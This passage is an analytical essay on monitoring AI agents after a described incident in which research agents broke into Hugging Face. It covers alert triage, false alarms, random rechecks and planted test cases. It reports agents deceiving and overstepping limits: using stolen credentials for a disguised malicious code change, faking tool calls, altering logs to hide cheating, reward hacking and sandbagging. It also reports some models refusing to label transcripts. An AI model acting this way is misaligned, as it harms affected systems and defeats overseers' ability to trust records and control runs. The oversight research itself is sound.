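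The new rule about pausing addresses the June decision more directly than the faster alerts do. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, C the cost of pausing a harmless run, and L the loss from letting a real problem continue. On average, pausing is better when

p > C / (C + L).

Suppose, for illustration, that a break-in would do 200 times as much harm as a needless pause. Staff should then pause a run whenever the alert has more than a 0.5% chance of being real. On 27 June, the responders already knew that agents were using the server as a route into the network, so they should have put the probability far above 0.5%. OpenAI applies a similar standard by making staff show that an alert is false before they let a run continue.

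However, the rule applies only to alerts that the monitoring system rates at the highest severity, and that rating is itself a triage decision. If an investigator gave an alert like the June one a moderate rating because it came from a hacking test, people would again be free to let the run continue. Codex's reviewer let some out-of-scope actions through because of ratings like this.

OpenAI is also writing down which kinds of behaviour require escalation, whether an employee notices them or a monitor flags them. Its examples include attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which staff had seen before July. Under this procedure, an observation like the one in May should reach the people who can stop a run. OpenAI plans to specify who those people are, and it is building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

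### Which models do the monitoring

OpenAI's published descriptions don't show that it relies on weaker models to watch stronger ones. The monitor it described in March used GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models at the time, so the monitor was about as capable as the coding agents it reviewed. In its August announcement, OpenAI didn't name the models behind the automated investigators.

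OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists activation probes as layer 0, followed by a "model-based reviewer", an "investigative agent" and an "automated investigation", after which people respond. The probes are far smaller than the agent, but they use the agent's own activations, so they aren't less capable models trying to follow its work from the outside. A weaker language model would make most sense as the layer 1 reviewer, which receives more cases than the later layers, but the label doesn't show whether OpenAI uses one there. Each stage uses more computing than the one before, but this doesn't show how the stages compare with the agent.

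If the investigators are as capable as the agents, they are more likely to understand what the agents did, but they may also share the agents' weaknesses. OpenAI lists messages from other agents among the causes of the incident, because those messages drew models away from their assigned goals. An investigator that reads the transcripts also reads those messages, though it may be less susceptible to them because it has a different task.

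Every layer after the probes also depends on an accurate record. Some of the models in the July incident had tried to alter their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. OpenAI found no case in which these attempts changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately read, and little sign that the models were trying to deceive human reviewers.

OpenAI's estimate of a day's warning may not apply to its newer models. The estimate depended on agents that wrote openly about what they were doing, and GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less revealing. The activation probes may partly compensate for this. But if a probe flags a run and the reasoning reveals little, the investigators have to judge the run mainly from the agent's actions.

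### From alerts to automatic stops

OpenAI has since extended similar monitoring to its customers. According to OpenAI, classifiers check the reasoning and actions of Astra-class models and automatically stop activity that may be unauthorised. Someone using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through the API stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

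These false alarms may make up a larger share of alerts as the agents improve and commit fewer real violations. In simulated versions of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach forbidden targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI has worked on stopping research runs more quickly. Its *Safety* news page lists a post from 9 November on Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published nine days later, covers sandboxes, blocking safeguards and monitoring from training to public release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), training takes place without an internet connection, work stops automatically if the monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and a model's output ends within 35 seconds when staff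 order a research workload to stop.

The automatic stop works without waiting for a person to decide, but only for one clearly defined event. If it had existed in July and had worked, it would have halted the agents when they got online on 8 July, three days before the break-in. It wouldn't have applied to the June alert if the only sign was scanning inside OpenAI's own network. In such cases people still have to decide, and the 35 seconds begin only after they do.

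Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are now independently evaluating OpenAI's monitoring systems, as well as its safeguards and its models' alignment, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November.

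## AI auditors, false alarms and the alerts nobody rechecks

After the Hugging Face break-in, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tried to work out what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI in July and August. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to get through one million tokens.

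The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed sub-agents. The work used roughly $400,000 of API credits, which OpenAI provided free. The agents chose which passages people would read, so they had a triager's influence even though they weren't handling alerts.

The AI auditors were also reading about similar AI systems. Around 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest ran on OpenAI's unreleased research model.

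### Errors in METR's log analysis

Some of the errors were ordinary mistakes in handling data. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it drew a figure, and the researchers didn't notice for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts.

Errors of judgement were harder to find. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a description that made the change look harmless. The analysis agent's summary didn't make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers had a second analysis agent review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because the other agents on the message board had approved the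 change. Those agents were taking part in the attack. Claude Code's classifier made a similar mistake about approval when it treated a user's vague request as consent.

The researchers spot-checked as much as they could. This was difficult because a message or a line of reasoning made little sense without its context, and the analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Changing the prompts helped somewhat. METR expects that other errors remain, and thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors it found. But people couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available.

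METR also couldn't rule out that the analysis agents had lied. It saw no specific case but wasn't confident it would have detected one. The transcripts were also slightly unreliable. In over 7% of them, an agent had faked tool calls so that the record showed a different command from the one that ran. All the fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

### Auditors tested on labelled transcripts

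The Hugging Face transcripts had no correct labels, so METR couldn't calculate how often its analysis agents were wrong. METR (2025) had labels for an earlier dataset, MALT, which contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on software and research tasks. The two main kinds of misconduct in MALT are reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

The reward hacks include 103 that agents committed without being prompted to. METR found them through unusual scores, keyword searches and some automated classification, and people then reviewed each one. It found no natural cases of sandbagging, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the agent's reasoning. At a 5% false-positive rate, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misconduct. Reading the agent's reasoning was essential for detecting sandbagging but made little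 difference for reward hacking, probably because reward hacks leave traces in the code.

In October 2026, Hall and Thompson reran these tests with METR's original prompt. They used GPT-5 and the much smaller GPT-5 nano from the first study, and added GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents working for real users. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but an operator who replaces an auditor with a newer model should check that the new model will label transcripts.

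At a 5% false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. OpenTools' news report on the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives 98% for GPT-5 on reward hacking and 71% to 81% for sandbagging. It also reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches.

Some of the cheating was blatant. In one run, OpenAI's o3 model edited a function that the grader also used so that every submission would get full marks, and explained this in its chain of thought. Every auditor that read the run labelled it correctly. The sandbagging result is weaker evidence about real agents, because the models were instructed to sandbag in every case and, as METR warns, many cases were obvious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. One team fine-tuned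 five models, some of which underperformed only under certain conditions. Another team couldn't reliably identify those models, even though it could examine the internals of all five and train them further.

False alarms from weaker auditors can be a bigger problem than the cases they miss. Kucukkurt and Elasky ran six monitors on 550 attacks and 550 harmless runs. The last column below is calculated from their results, assuming 1% of runs are harmful.

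| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate | False alarms per real catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 2.4% | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5% | 31.5% | 34 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 86.0% | 20.4% | 23 |
| Qwen3.6 Flash | 61.1% | 11.8% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 48.5% | 3.1% | 6 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 14.7% | 7.6% | 51 |

Kimi K3 caught 472 attacks with 13 false alarms, while Qwen3.8 27B caught 473 with 112. A different threshold would change a monitor's detection rate and its false alarm rate, so the table doesn't fully rank the monitors.

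### Why false alarms lead to another triager

With 3,000 false alarms and 2,000 real catches, 40% of the 5,000 alerts are real. A team that spent an hour on each alert would spend 3,000 hours on harmless runs.

Most operators would see a much worse ratio than this, because misconduct is rarer in ordinary use. An auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would produce this ratio if about 3.3% of runs involved misconduct. If only 0.1% of runs involved misconduct, the same auditor would raise about 102,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. METR warns against treating the share of misconduct in MALT as a natural rate, because METR searched for these cases.

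Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The reason is that an estimate can correct for known error rates without sorting the real alerts from the false ones:

share of harmful runs = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

If an auditor with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate flags 8% of runs, about 4% of all runs are harmful. But this way of estimating the harmful share is unreliable when harm is rare. If 0.1% of runs are harmful and the false-positive rate is 5.1% rather than the assumed 5%, the estimate is 0.23%, more than double the true share.

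A team that has to act on individual cases can't use this shortcut, so it will be tempted to let a second model clear the alerts. Suppose this triager dismisses 95% of the 3,000 false alarms and 10% of the 2,000 real ones. The team then receives 1,950 alerts instead of 5,000, and 92% of them are real. With fewer alerts to read and most of them real, people are less likely to stop paying attention the way the testers who answered Claude Code's permission prompts did. But the triager has also dismissed 200 real problems.

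The team can't see this loss in the alerts it receives. If the triager dismissed 40% of the real alerts instead of 10%, the team would have an even shorter queue, and 89% of its alerts would still be real. Somebody has to recheck the dismissed alerts to find the real ones among them.

### Rechecking dismissed alerts at random

The simplest way is to pick dismissed alerts at random and have people review them. In the example above, about one dismissed alert in 15 is real, so a sample of 100 would almost certainly expose the problem.

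In MALT, METR labelled 8,229 runs as harmless without a person reading each one. Based on the runs people did read, it estimates that about 6% of those labels, or around 490, are wrong.

Rechecks work much less well when real problems are rare. If a share q of the dismissed alerts is real, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that would still produce an empty sample at least 5% of the time is the 95% upper bound:

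q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

In the base-rate example at the start, the second stage dismissed about 76,000 alerts. If people recheck 3,000 of them and find no real problem, the upper bound on the share of dismissed alerts that were true is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is 76 alerts. Rechecking 3,000 alerts takes 250 hours at five minutes each, and the operator still can't rule out that 76 true alerts were suppressed.

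The triager passed on about 86 real alerts, so if it dismissed another 76, it kept only 53% of the real alerts it received. The clean sample is therefore consistent with the triager keeping every real alert or losing almost half of them. In the example, it actually dismissed 9 or 10, and a sample of 3,000 would miss them all about two times in three.

To show with 95% confidence that the triager dismissed fewer than ten real alerts, people would have to recheck about 19,700 randomly chosen dismissed alerts and find no real ones. At five minutes each, this would take about 1,640 hours, nearly five times as long as reading the alerts the triager kept. Random rechecks alone therefore can't certify a triager when harm is rare, but they should be part of any system because they can expose a very bad one.

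The calculation also assumes that people recognise a real problem when they read it. The human auditors who reviewed research assignments caught little more than half of the sabotage. At that detection rate, the bound of 76 would rise to about 140. The auditors also flagged about a third of the honest assignments. In a sample of 3,000, that would mean around 1,000 false alarms, which someone would have to resolve before the operator could call the sample clean.

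An operator can find more real problems by rechecking the alerts that the triager was least sure about. Suppose half of the suppressed true alerts are among the 3,800 dismissed alerts with the highest suspicion scores. Rechecking 3,000 of those would find three or four real problems on average, about ten times as many as a random sample of the same size. But this doesn't bound the number of true alerts among the other dismissed alerts, and a monitor can be confident when it is wrong, as Jev was about the prompt injections it missed, so it makes sense to keep part of the sample random.

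A stronger model could recheck every dismissed alert, and this may soon be affordable. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested models on finding errors in policy research. The best recall rose from around 30% to 99% in eighteen months, and the lowest price for catching half of the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. However, agents' transcripts differ from policy research, and a second model may classify the same conduct as acceptable as the first did, which happened with METR's second analysis agent. Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, the second model would reopen about 760 harmless alerts to find at most 9 or 10 real ones.

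Random checks may also deter misconduct. Gans and Holden (2026) study this with an economic model of enforcement in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* Inspections can be rare if the penalty is large enough, and developers set an agent's penalties in the training objective. In their model, rare audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance what will be audited. But stronger auditing also leaves the remaining violations better hidden.

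The agents in OpenAI's test behaved in line with that last result. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and check how they got their answers, and they worked hard to get around this check, which OpenAI hadn't implemented. When a triager rechecks an alert and finds nothing wrong, that finding is therefore only as reliable as the records it is based on.

### Planting known cases

Because real problems are rare, an operator can stage misconduct, add the resulting alerts to the triager's queue, and count how many the triager dismisses. Every staged case directly tests the triager's recall, whereas nearly all randomly rechecked alerts are harmless.

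If the triager dismisses 30 of 300 planted cases, its miss rate on such cases is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 14%. The operator can then estimate how many real alerts it has lost. If m is the miss rate and K the number of real alerts that the triager kept, the number it dismissed is about

K × m / (1 − m).

The triage model kept 86 real alerts, so a 10% miss rate implies that it dismissed about 10 other real alerts, with a confidence interval of 6 to 14. This estimate is far more precise than the bound of 76 obtained from ten times as many rechecks.

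The estimate is right only if the triager dismisses real alerts at the same rate as planted ones. If it dismissed 40% of the real alerts, it would have missed about 57 of them instead of 10. A random recheck of 3,000 dismissed alerts would still find none of them about one time in ten, so the operator might not learn that the planted cases were too easy.

There are good reasons to expect different results on real and staged misconduct. Jev did much worse on Olickel's real hazards than on Beno's synthetic ones, and Claude Code's auto mode missed a larger share of real overeager actions than of synthetic data leaks. But both comparisons involve different kinds of misconduct, so staging may not explain the whole gap.

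Planted cases can only include misconduct that their writers have thought of. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that agents doing research will make errors unlike human ones, and that optimisation will concentrate their mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. If the same is true of misconduct, cases written by people will least resemble the real problems that matter most. Planted cases also become less useful once a developer has tuned the triager on them. Anthropic avoided this in the Apollo Research pilot by retesting on attacks it hadn't seen.

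Staging can also leave clues. An agent told to misbehave often mentions the instruction, and removing the mention changes the text. For MALT, METR put every reasoning trace, including those from ordinary runs, through the same editing step so that a monitor couldn't identify the staged runs by their editing.

The operator also needs to plant harmless cases. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) describes auditors trained to question another model and find a behaviour hidden in its instructions. When rewarded for alarming findings or for identifying the hidden behaviour, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming results or announce conclusions they hadn't established. The researchers fixed this by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model and by leaving half of the training targets with nothing to find. The resulting auditor, built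 on the small Claude Haiku 4.5, matched Claude Opus 4.6 overall and rarely raised false alarms. A developer that tunes a triager only on planted misconduct may likewise end up with one that escalates everything.

### Problems that surface some other way

Operators sometimes learn of real problems without the triager, such as when a user complains, an employee notices something odd, or another company reports a break-in. The operator can then check what the monitoring did in each case. There may have been no alert, the triager may have dismissed one, or people may have received one and let the run continue, as they did on 27 June.

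These reports also allow a rough estimate of the total number of real problems. Suppose people learn of 20 real problems by other routes, and the triager had passed on 16 of them. If the two routes are independent, the triager catches about 80% of all real problems. Since it passed on 86, the total would be about 108, with around 22 missed or dismissed. With only 20 reports, though, the true share it catches could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%.

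Employees and monitors aren't independent checks, because both tend to notice conspicuous misconduct. This makes the monitors look better than they are. OpenAI's earlier monitor caught every case that employees had reported, but that record may overstate its performance for the same reason.

METR checked whether its transcripts were complete by comparing them with a separate record of the same events, the message board. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An operator can similarly use server logs, billing records or deleted files to draw a random sample of consequential changes, then trace each one to an agent's run and the triager's decision about it. This finds only misconduct that leaves evidence outside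 the transcript, but it can find misconduct that no monitor flagged.
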